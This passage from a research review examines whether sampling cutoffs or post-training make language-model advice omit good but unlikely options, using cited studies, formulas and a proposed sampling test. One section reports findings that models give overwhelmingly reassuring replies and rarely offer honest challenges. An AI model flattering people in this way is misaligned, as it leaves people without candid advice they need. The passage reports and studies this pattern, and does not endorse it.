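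The share of failures that start early depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traced each failed run to the first mistake the agent could not recover from. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, about 78% of failures began while the agent was still looking for a direction. On GAIA, where agents more often went wrong when putting the answer together, the figure was about 6%. A request for an obscure supplier seems closer to BrowseComp.

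In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,243 failed runs by eight models. The most common cause of failure, at 27.2%, was mishandling the possible answers the agent was considering. Almost half of the decisive errors came in the last third of the run. This seems to place the problem later than the other studies do, but Liang and colleagues kept only failures that annotators could explain from the record of the run. That probably leaves out many cases where no search returned the right page.

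## Is the option lost at the cutoff, or was it already too unlikely?

A language model can be given Gale's profile and still never name Gale, for one of two reasons. The model may give Gale a reasonable probability, only for the sampling rule to delete the option. In the earlier example, switching off the cutoff gave Gale an 87% chance of appearing in 100 draws. Alternatively, training may have already pushed Gale's probability down to something like 0.00001. The cutoff would still delete Gale in that case, but switching it off would give Gale only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 100 draws.

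The remedy depends on whether the cutoff removed the option or training had already made it improbable. A developer can loosen a cutoff in a minute if the interface allows it, but making an improbable option more likely takes a different request, a different model or more training.

### Valid answers and varied answers

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, study why language models rarely give answers that are both acceptable and varied. They define validity as the total probability that the model gives to valid answers. Diversity measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over those answers:

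Diversity = e^H / |V|

V is the set of valid answers, |V| is its size, and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over valid answers alone. The term e^H is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. If all seven suppliers in the earlier example are valid, e^H is about 4.2 and diversity is 0.60. Top-k at 3 lowers diversity to 0.36, while validity stays at 1.

Under this definition, all valid answers are equally desirable. That suits a random draw better than advice, because the manufacturer wants to see the best supplier more often than the seventh best.

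A model is order-calibrated if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. If it isn't, no cutoff can keep all the valid tokens and remove all the invalid ones. A model is shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. A model is order-calibrated but not shape-calibrated if, for example, it ranks all seven suppliers above every nonsensical token but gives the first supplier 99% of the probability.

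### Good words far down the list

To find out which tokens were valid, Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced a model to continue a partial answer with a particular token, then let it finish by always choosing the most probable next token. A second model scored the result for grammar, sense and overall quality. The forced token counted as valid if the scores passed a threshold of 9 out of 10. These labels are noisy, since the second model's judgments matched human labels only about 81% of the time.

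In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had begun a story with the word "In". The 201st most probable next token, "Obsidian", led to a story that scored 10. The 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story", which scored 7. The 10,002nd, "Eco-Station", led to another 10. Top-k at 50 would exclude both openings that scored 10, and a cutoff loose enough to include "Eco-Station" would also admit a great many bad tokens. But a token that far down the list is so improbable that the model would hardly ever choose it even without a cutoff.

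The researchers then measured local precision, the share of allowed tokens that are valid, and local recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable after the cut, for each possible cutoff. Even among the best cutoffs, raising one lowered the other, and the trade-off grew worse over the three consecutive tokens tested.

The study used 14 models in total. In a comparison of nine model sizes from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, larger models had a slightly better trade-off between precision and recall. But at a precision of 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with size.

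Banayeeanzade and colleagues also proved that small losses at each token can become a large loss over a whole answer. Their theorem measures losses of precision and recall as negative logarithms. A step is hard if keeping the precision loss to η or less always costs at least ρ in recall. If an answer has m hard steps and at least a share 1 − δ of the outputs must be valid, then

share of valid answers still reachable ≤ exp(−ρ × [m − log(1/(1 − δ))/η])

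when the number in square brackets is positive. The proof works like a budget. The precision of the whole answer is the product of the precisions at each step, so the logarithmic losses add up, and their total cannot exceed log(1/(1 − δ)). Only a few steps can lose more than η before the budget runs out. Every other hard step must lose at least ρ in recall.

Suppose 90% of outputs must be valid, η is 0.01 and ρ is 0.1. The 10% of outputs allowed to be invalid then leaves room for ten loose steps. If answers have 30 hard steps, the system can reach at most 14% of the valid ones. If they have 60, it can reach at most 0.7%.

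Nobody has measured how many hard steps a real piece of advice contains. The proof also assumes the program is equally likely to pick any allowed token, which isn't true of ordinary samplers. And the theorem counts exact wordings, so an option can survive even if a cutoff removes most of its wordings.

### What a perfect filter recovers

Banayeeanzade and colleagues next built an oracle, a filter that used the judge's labels to allow only valid tokens. They applied it to the first two tokens of each output and generated the rest normally. For each of the other rules, they chose the temperature and cutoff that gave the greatest diversity while keeping validity at least 0.8. The table shows embedding diversity, the average difference in meaning between pairs of outputs.

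| Rule | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| No filter | 0.25 |

Sampling without a filter was no more varied than top-p and less varied than top-k. This is probably because high temperatures let in too much nonsense without a filter, so only lower temperatures meet the validity requirement. Top-k removes much of the nonsense, which makes higher temperatures usable. The result is evidence against the simplest form of the first explanation, in which removing the cutoff restores the missing variety.

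The oracle's lead of 0.07 over top-k suggests that ranking tokens by probability excludes some useful ones, but the lead is modest given that each average had a spread of 0.11 to 0.15. The oracle also seems to have drawn evenly from the valid tokens, at least at the first step, so some of its lead may come from flatter probabilities rather than a better list of candidates.

### Why US states and random digits differ

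Some tasks need no judge because the complete set of valid answers is known. For these, a weaker oracle received only the number of valid tokens at each step. If there were 20, it kept the 20 most probable tokens, so it could succeed only if the valid tokens ranked above all the others.

With this oracle, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named random US states with perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, but the ordinary rules could not place the cutoff where those tokens ended. A better cutoff with a suitable temperature would therefore bring back the missing states.

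The results for random digits were less clear. The paper's main text reports that the oracle did not immediately reach high diversity even when any digit was allowed, but its appendix reports that it often came close to perfect across four model families. When the digits also had to meet a condition on their sum, the oracle clearly fell short. Which digits were valid then depended on the earlier ones, and the models ranked some invalid digits above valid ones, so no cutoff could keep all the valid digits and exclude all the invalid ones.

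A request for advice may resemble either task. Asking for any firm that machines valve bodies is more like asking for the name of a state. If the firm must also hold a certain certificate and deliver within three weeks, the request is more like asking for digits with a required sum, because a valid answer must meet several conditions at once.

Even perfect ranking doesn't guarantee variety. A second theorem covers a simplified model in which all valid tokens rank first and probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of the valid tokens but also makes the invalid ones ranked below them more likely. For an answer with ten choices, each between two valid tokens, diversity cannot exceed about 24% if validity must be at least 90%, or 2% if it must be at least 99%.

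### Options that vanish without a cutoff

The best evidence that the option was already too unlikely comes from tasks in which a cutoff makes almost no difference. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

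Across several such tasks, the gap between the two highest logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. At a gap of 14, the second option is about 1.2 million times less likely than the first (e¹⁴). To restore the 70:30 ratio, the temperature T would have to satisfy

e^(14/T) = 70/30

which gives a temperature of about 16.5. The interface allows a maximum of 2, at which the first option is still about 1,100 times more likely. Top-p would remove B, but B would almost never appear without top-p either.

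Forbidding a model's most common answer doesn't spread the probability evenly over the other answers. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found a similar effect in stories by 20 models, where banning the most overused character names made other names overused.

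Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, calculated a small model's output probabilities exactly, so chance in the draws did not affect the results. They measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, and runs from 0 to 1. The median error was 0.37 before the model had drawn anything. On types of distribution not seen in training, choosing the best temperature for each task removed only 19% of the sampling error, while training the model to match stated probabilities removed 36%.

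A correct answer can also be too unlikely to appear even without a cutoff. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question without a cutoff. They also trained a simple classifier to judge possible answers from the models' internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

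Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models are also worse at recalling obscure facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts when given the Wikipedia text that led up to them. But without thinking first, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked in other ways. This second test was demanding because a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly more than half the time. The gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points in the first test but often more than 25 points in the second. When allowed to think first, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

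These experiments used random choices and factual questions instead of advice. They may overstate the failure rate in the manufacturer's case, since Gale's profile is in the model's context. But they show that an option can be practically unreachable even when its probability is above zero and no rule has removed it.

### How training narrows the choice

A base model learns to predict a very large collection of text. Developers then use post-training to make it follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers. Preference training, for which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one common method, uses pairs of answers in which a person or a model has marked one as better. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards answers that score well, for instance because a program has checked that they are correct.

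Preference data can favour familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence of typicality bias, the tendency of annotators to prefer responses that are already likely under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of preference training:

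P_new(y) = P_base(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Σ P_base(z) × e^(β r(z))

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and the sum covers all possible answers z. A larger β lets training move the model further from the base model. Suppose two suppliers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other. The lower-reward supplier's share falls to 27% at β = 10 and to 0.7% at β = 50.

Typicality bias has a similar effect on Gale. If all seven suppliers are equally good but the reward includes a bonus proportional to log P_base, the formula raises each base probability to a power greater than 1 and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The table shows the probabilities for powers of 2 and 3.

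| | Base model | Power of 2 | Power of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading supplier | 50% | 78% | 91% |
| Gale | 2% | 0.12% | 0.006% |
| Names that top-p at 0.9 keeps | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Both explanations can be true. Training makes Gale less likely, and by concentrating probability on the most likely names, it also makes top-p remove more of the others. In this idealised case, a temperature of 2 or 3 would exactly reverse the change. Real training doesn't raise every option's probability to the same power, which may be why even the best temperatures helped so little in Arabi and colleagues' experiments.

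Earlier research often blamed preference training, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Newer work has tracked models through each stage and found that the data also matters. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model, on 15 tasks. They measured how much outputs differed in meaning, and expressed each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

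| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | only stage | 93% |

The Think version's SFT data came from only two other models, while the Instruct version's came from a wider range. That fits Think's larger early drop in variety, but the data wasn't the only difference, because Instruct started from Think's SFT model. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but was less accurate. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

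Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test and 57% to 64% on mathematics, but less than 10% on one of the programming tests. Removing bad suppliers is useful, so a fall in overall diversity doesn't by itself show that a model has lost good options. The researchers used top-p at 0.95 throughout, so their figures combine the effects of training and the cutoff.

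Jang and colleagues found a steadier pattern in the older OLMo 2. The total variation distance between its draws and the requested probabilities was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL. More training alone does not explain the increase. For a version of Qwen2.5 with additional training on code and other ordinary text, the distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

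Narrow fine-tuning examples are a plausible cause. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Using more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. Asking for several different stories at once helped but did not close the gap. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a case in which researchers traced one model's tendency to write about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

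Fine-tuning can also make facts harder to recall without clearly erasing them. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training on a specialised subject lowered a model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed steady or rose slightly. Those tests covered different facts, so they don't prove that the model retained the answers it failed to give on TriviaQA.

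### When models vary too much

Mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few typical answers, is not universal. In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with people. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For computer programs, which rarely match exactly, they used the average similarity instead. The collision ratio is

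R = model's collision probability / people's collision probability

A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. A ratio below 1 means it varies more than people do.

On three large social surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers varied too little. On CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' answers varied too much and others' too little. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

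This fits the finding that more fine-tuning reduced the variety of stories. Fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety in its training data, so it reduces variety if the examples are narrow but can increase it if they are a broad sample of human answers. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution is from the human one. A model whose distribution is close enough to the human one must therefore have about the same variety as human answers.

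A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the model chose the same options as people. A model that chose evenly among four unsuitable suppliers would have the same collision probability as people who chose evenly among four good ones, so the ratio would be 1 even though the model had missed every good option.

### A test with three runs

A reader with an open model can test the two explanations on a particular request. The test needs some suppliers known to be suitable and some decoys known to be unsuitable. Every supplier's profile should be in the model's context each time, so that the retriever can't affect the result.

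1. Send the request 300 times with the usual settings and record which suppliers appear.
2. Send it another 300 times at the same temperature with every cutoff switched off, including any that the software applies by default.
3. For each suitable supplier missing from the first run, start a new conversation and ask whether it meets the request. Ask the same question about the decoys.

| With cutoff | Without cutoff | Direct question | Likely explanation |
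|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Appears | Suitable | The cutoff removed it |
| Missing | Missing | Suitable | It was already too unlikely |
| Missing | Missing | Unsuitable | The model misjudged it or lacked information |
| Missing | Appears | Unsuitable | It appeared by chance, or the model is inconsistent |

If Gale's probability without the cutoff is 2%, 300 draws will almost certainly include it. If training has reduced the probability to 0.12%, the draws will miss it 69% of the time. An option that never appears in 300 draws could still have a probability of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. A single appearance is also weak evidence. A supplier with a probability of 0.5% in both runs has a 22% chance of being missing from each, so it could easily appear in only the second by luck. Repeating the first two runs would guard against this.

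The tester should also count unsuitable and nonsensical answers in the second run. If they increase sharply, the cutoff was removing bad options along with the good one.

Direct questions can make a model seem to know more than it does. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the matching words. The models failed all 21 attempts for 15% to 29% of the English words, but recognised most of those words in a four-option test. However, when the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, the models chose the replacement in 28% to 41% of cases. In the supplier test, "yes" answers for Gale therefore mean little if the decoys get nearly as many.

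Giving the model a hint is a stronger check. After the models had failed, Xia and colleagues gave them the first letter of the English word, which raised the rate of correct answers by 50 percentage points compared with retrying without a hint. A tester could ask for a suitable supplier whose name begins with G, but this also narrows the search, so a correct answer doesn't prove that Gale was already a candidate before the hint. The researchers also repeated the word test on their two smallest models with top-p at 0.9. The cutoff caused more failures, but the ratio of recognised to unrecognised words stayed similar.

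A "no" from the adviser can also be misleading. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of various cultural disagreements, such as individual choice versus group interests. The models became worse at following instructions to take the other side and at recognising which answer represented it. Further training on recognition questions restored much of the lost ability. If post-training has taught an adviser to favour large, established firms, it may have weakened the adviser's ability to recognise when a small one fits. The tester should therefore check a "no" against Gale's actual prices, certificates and delivery times.

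## Does this narrowing show up in the advice people receive?

Narrowing is harder to measure in advice than in random digits or US states, because nobody has a complete list of the good answers. Researchers therefore compare a model's advice with other sources, such as what people on a forum recommended or what other models wrote. These comparisons can show that advice is narrow, but researchers would have to change the cutoff and keep everything else the same to show that it caused the narrowing.

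### Products left off the list

Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, measured coverage and selection separately. They collected requests for cars, laptops and headphones posted on Reddit in early 2019, along with the products other users named in reply. For each request, they asked a model for three lists of 20 products that might suit it, including less obvious ones, and merged the lists. They counted a request as covered if any of the forum's products appeared among the first 40 names. The model then chose one product from its own list, and the researchers repeated this choice three times.

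| Product | Model | Requests covered | Forum product chosen when listed | Forum product chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Llama-70B | 76.6% | 26.5% | 20% |
| Cars | GPT-5.4 | 80.7% | 30.9% | 25% |
| Laptops | Llama-70B | 95.5% | 47.0% | 45% |
| Laptops | GPT-5.4 | 90.3% | 24.9% | 23% |
| Headphones | Llama-70B | 57.1% | 39.3% | 22% |
| Headphones | GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 24.0% | 16% |
| Headphones | Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.5% | 35.1% | 27% |

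Coverage varied more between products than between models. Across six models, it ranged from 89% to 96% for laptops and from 49% to 76% for headphones. Even so, most of the disagreement with the forum arose when models chose from their lists. GPT-5.4 left the forum's cars off its list for 19% of requests, but for another 56% it listed one and chose something else.

The difference between the two failures would matter in medicine too. A doctor reading a model's list of possible diagnoses can still order a test for a rare disease ranked tenth, but has nothing to follow up if the disease is missing from the list.

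Hallak and colleagues varied one cutoff, the length of the list. When they shortened it from 40 names to 10, Llama's coverage of car requests fell from 76.6% to 59.6%. They did not compare sampling rules, so their results can't show whether top-p or a similar rule removed the products that never appeared.

A separate test suggests that many of those products were unlikely to begin with. For 156 car requests, the researchers calculated how much the request changed Llama's probability for the name of one forum product. The request typically multiplied the probability of each token by about 5.8 for products that made the list and by about 0.6 for products that didn't, though the second figure was not clearly different from no change. But 28 of the 69 missing products became more likely, just not by enough to make the list.

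### A forum favourite can be bad advice

None of this shows that the forum was right. Hallak and colleagues warn that several products may suit a request and that the forum's answer may be poor. In 82% of car requests, the top forum product came from a single comment. The software that extracted product names also picked up products that people had criticised. When the researchers checked 197 names from the headphone requests against the original comments, only 52 were specific products that commenters had clearly endorsed, and 71 were fragments or not products.

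The gap in headphone coverage remained after this check. The six models covered between 47.5% and 72.5% of the 40 requests with a genuine endorsement, including endorsements that were conditional or named only a product family. Coverage was far lower in a similar check on computer hardware, where Llama listed an endorsed product for only 36 of 194 requests. However, some of those requests were about reusing old parts or choosing software, so people did not always need a list of products to buy.

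The models rarely switched to the forum's suggestion when they saw it. In another experiment, Hallak and colleagues showed six models their own car recommendation next to a forum alternative, without saying where either came from, and repeated the comparison with the order reversed. The models chose the forum's car both times in 1.9% to 6.5% of cases. For laptops, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the forum's option both times in 11.0% and 10.2% of cases. Each model was judging its own answer, so this is weak evidence that the original advice was good. It does show that a model often keeps its recommendation even after seeing a product it had left out.

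To test selection alone, the researchers supplied a list of five products, one from the forum and four popular ones. When they asked four models which car was "best in general", the models chose the forum's car at most 9% of the time. When the researchers included the person's request and asked for the best car for that person, the models chose it between 57% and 63% of the time.

That is weak evidence that models can recognise a less popular option that fits, because a rule that ignored the request and always picked the least popular car would have scored 86%. In a fairer version with two cars that the forum mentioned about equally often, the models that picked one chose the forum's recommendation 55% to 63% of the time, and only Claude Opus 4.8 did clearly better than chance.

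The models also made mistakes when the right answer was clearer. Given one product that matched a shopping search and three irrelevant ones, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the match 73.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 picked it 70.2% of the time. Shortened titles and faulty labels may explain some of the errors.

### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much asking a second model would help a buyer find the missing options. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They then turned the answers into embeddings and measured how similar they were. On this scale, unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers score 1.

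When one model answered the same prompt several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in China and the United States, had an average similarity of 0.81 and used some of the same phrases in a product description.

These tests used top-p at 0.9. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p at a temperature of 2, and 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8. They did not run the models without a cutoff, so the study can't separate the effect of sampling from that of training. The study is also limited in what it shows about advice, because its prompts came from a larger collection in which 58% asked for creative writing and only 15% for brainstorming or ideas.

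Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) questioned the similarity scale in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, so they score high even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but it is much smaller than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

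Schaeffer's group also counted ideas directly by asking 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and collecting 750 answers. About 80% compared time to a river, but the answers contained 37 different comparisons. Most of the rare ones came from models that offered several metaphors at once, and 26 of the 37 never appeared in an answer that gave only one. This resembles Gale's position in the supplier example, where a longer list made it possible to select an option under some sampling rules. The group used top-p at 0.9 for most of the models and did not test whether removing it would add comparisons.

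People also compare time to a river, so a count of how often models do so needs a human baseline, which Jiang's study lacked. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides one for 23 models in 13 languages. Answers to the same prompts had an average similarity of 0.857 when they came from one model, 0.750 when they came from different models, and 0.657 when they came from different people. Switching models therefore gave more variety than asking the same model again, but less than asking different people. Human answers may also vary more in style, which would explain part of the gap between models and people. The gap also doesn't show whether training or a sampling rule produced it.

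### Advice that nearly always reassures

Models can also narrow advice by treating everyone who asks in the same way. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied 1,280 personal situations that people had described on Reddit. For each one, they compared a reply that the forum's users had favoured with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A language model sorted the replies into five approaches:

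- support that respects the person's judgement;
- an honest challenge;
- neutral, practical help;
- comfort that bypasses the person's judgement;
- harsh criticism that offers no way forward.

Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies were supportive, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The effective number of approaches was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. Using a different model to sort the replies changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

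Replies that differ in approach can still recommend the same option, as when a gentle reply and a blunt one both advise someone to leave a job. But replies that only reassure seldom include some options, such as apologising or admitting a mistake.

Kumar and colleagues traced part of the pattern to training. In Olmo 3, the share of supportive replies rose from 26.9% in the base version to 74.0% in the final one. They did not test sampling cutoffs, which may have added to the effect. They also sampled six replies from the final version for each situation. When the situation called for an honest challenge, at least one of the six offered it only 7.9% of the time. Giving the model guidance drawn from a human reply raised that to between 22% and 23% on a smaller set of situations, which suggests that it could challenge people constructively but rarely did so without a hint.

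Training Olmo to imitate human replies restored the variety but made the advice worse. The effective number of approaches rose from 2.33 to more than 4, but many of the new challenges were merely harsh. In a blind test, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the imitations above the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time, even when they judged what would help most in the long run.

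Kumar and colleagues then used human replies only to guide the model's approach, let the model write its own words, and rewarded quality. A second group of 159 raters expected this version to be more helpful in the long run than the original, though they also saw more potential for harm. Both groups predicted the effects of the advice, and nobody followed up with people who had received it.

### Popular choices from a list of two

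An agent that chooses on someone's behalf can narrow the results even when its list of options is complete. In *The Basic B*** Effect*, Matz, Horton and Goethals used data from 1,000 Americans who had shared their Facebook profiles between 2007 and 2012. They arranged 100 pages that each person followed into 50 pairs and asked GPT-4o which page in each pair it would recommend. One version of the agent was given no information about the person, while a personalised version received their age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their posts.

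The person already followed both pages, and the prompt included both. Any narrowing therefore came from selection, and the study provides no evidence about options that a cutoff removed earlier.

Both agents favoured popular pages slightly more than picking at random from each pair would have, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. The personalised agent reduced the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. The personalised agent seems to have kept people closer to their own tastes by giving them more of the same.

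The study analysed about 42,000 pairs, excluding those for which at least one agent had not clearly named a page. It used the random pick as its human baseline because no participant ever chose between the two pages. If people also tend to pick the more popular page when they can have only one, this baseline makes the agents look more conformist than they are.

### Narrower than what?

A human adviser can be narrow too. Suppose 100 pump manufacturers each ask a different consultant, and every consultant always recommends the same firm, but the consultants as a group recommend ten firms equally often. Now suppose all 100 manufacturers ask one model instead, which names the leading firm 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the shares:

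HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms. For the model, this is 1 / (0.8² + 4 × 0.05²), or about 1.5. For a single consultant it is 1, so a manufacturer who asks repeatedly gets slightly more variety from the model than from the consultant. But across the whole market, the effective number falls from 10 to about 1.5.

The right baseline therefore depends on the question. Kumar's human replies came from many people, so the figure of 3.87 describes the group, and any one of those people might have used the same approach every time. The group is a reasonable baseline for asking whether a widely used model makes advice more uniform across society. It is too demanding for judging the advice a model gives someone who would otherwise have asked one friend.

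Many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have used a search engine. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 308 Americans, 187 of whom used chatbots. They used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to measure how concentrated these people's website visits were after each query. A lower HHI means the visits were more evenly spread across sites.

| Starting point | HHI, next five minutes | HHI, whole session |
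|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.639 | 0.634 |
| Search, by people who also use chatbots | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| Search, by people who don't use chatbots | 0.674 | 0.654 |

The abstract of this preliminary draft says that traffic after chatbot queries was no more concentrated than traffic after searches. The main text says it was less concentrated, but the evidence better supports the abstract. Among people who used both tools, the difference in concentration was tiny and reversed when measured over the whole session. On another measure, entropy, visits after chatbot queries were slightly more varied in both periods.

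These results count against the idea that chatbots send each user to fewer places than search does. But the index measures how one person's visits were spread. If a chatbot sent every manufacturer to the same three supplier sites, each manufacturer's visits would look fairly varied even though all the other suppliers got none. Requests for advice also made up only about 1% of the informational chatbot conversations, which were two-thirds of the total. And people choose which tool to use for which task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the chatbot, let alone the effect of a cutoff inside it.

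### Do people look beyond the answer?

A missing supplier does less harm if the buyer also searches elsewhere. Gholami and colleagues found that people visited an outside website within five minutes of about 70% of chatbot queries, compared with 64% of searches by the same group. But those visits could have been for any purpose. A buyer might look for alternatives in a supplier directory, place an order with the recommended firm, or read the news.

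When people used a chatbot without a search engine, they visited about six websites per session, compared with 17 when they used search alone. Most of this gap seems to come from chatbot sessions being shorter, because no clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for session length and compared each person's sessions with one another. Sessions that combined both tools included about two more websites than similar sessions with search alone, perhaps because people use both for complicated tasks.

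In 60% of the sessions where people switched between search and the chatbot only once, they went from search to the chatbot and finished there. The data don't show whether those people got a good answer or simply stopped looking.

Longer-term data from 4,394 people who began using chatbots in 2023 and early 2024 show an increase in the number of different websites they visited each week. Gholami and colleagues caution that people may have taken up chatbots just when they had more to research.

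Indirect evidence also suggests that the options on a list affect what people choose. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) presented 307 moral dilemmas, first with two possible actions and then with two more. One added action was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict. People chose the added actions about 60% of the time.

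Random picking would have put 50% of choices on the added options, so their total share is less striking than it looks. But the compromises alone drew 35% to 38% of choices, well above the 25% expected by chance. The added options were missing from the original dilemmas because the researchers had written only two options for each, not because a sampling rule had removed the others. The experiment also doesn't show how many people would have thought of a compromise without seeing one on the list.

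## When is an unlikely option worth keeping?

No adviser can list every option, so it will always leave out some good ones. How much each omission matters depends on how valuable the option might have been and on who chooses from the list.

The earlier calculation of the pump manufacturer's 20-point shortfall used each supplier's true value. Nobody knows those values when the system makes the cut, so its cost has to be an average over what each option might turn out to be worth:

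cost of a cut = E[value of the best option overall] − E[value of the best option left on the list]

E stands for the expected value, or average. The definition assumes a final judge who can tell the options apart.

### Two places, three suppliers

Suppose the list has room for two suppliers. Suppliers A and B would each save the manufacturer 10 for certain. Supplier C has an untested process with a 10% chance of saving 60 and would otherwise save nothing, so it would save 6 on average.

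Ranking by average puts A and B on the list, which yields 10. A list of A and C yields more if the judge can see the true values, because the judge takes C when it is worth 60 and A the rest of the time:

0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15

A list of all three would also yield 15. Cutting C therefore lowers the yield by 5, while cutting B leaves it unchanged, even though B has a higher average than C.

A judge who picks at random between A and C gets only 8, the average of 10 and 6. Most judges fall in between. If the judge picks C with probability h when C is good and probability f when it is worthless, the list yields 10 + 5h − 9f.

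| Judge | h | f | Yield from A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees true values | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

Replacing B with C improves the result only if the judge is right more than about 64% of the time. An unreliable judge could still get 10 by always choosing A, so the harm comes when such a judge acts on its guesses instead.

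Automated judges can be quite unreliable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied systems that generate many answers and submit one. On a mathematics test, Llama-3-8B, an older small model, produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote among its answers was right for only about 43%. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), three methods for selecting an answer stopped improving at around 100 samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose past 95%.

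Adding judges doesn't always help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one test fooled at least six of eight language models. When there are many candidates, a majority vote among judges improves the result only if it raises the acceptance rate for right answers by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones. If voting raised the rate for right answers from 80% to 90% and the rate for wrong answers from 20% to 30%, the submitted answers would become less accurate.

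### Weitzman's search rule

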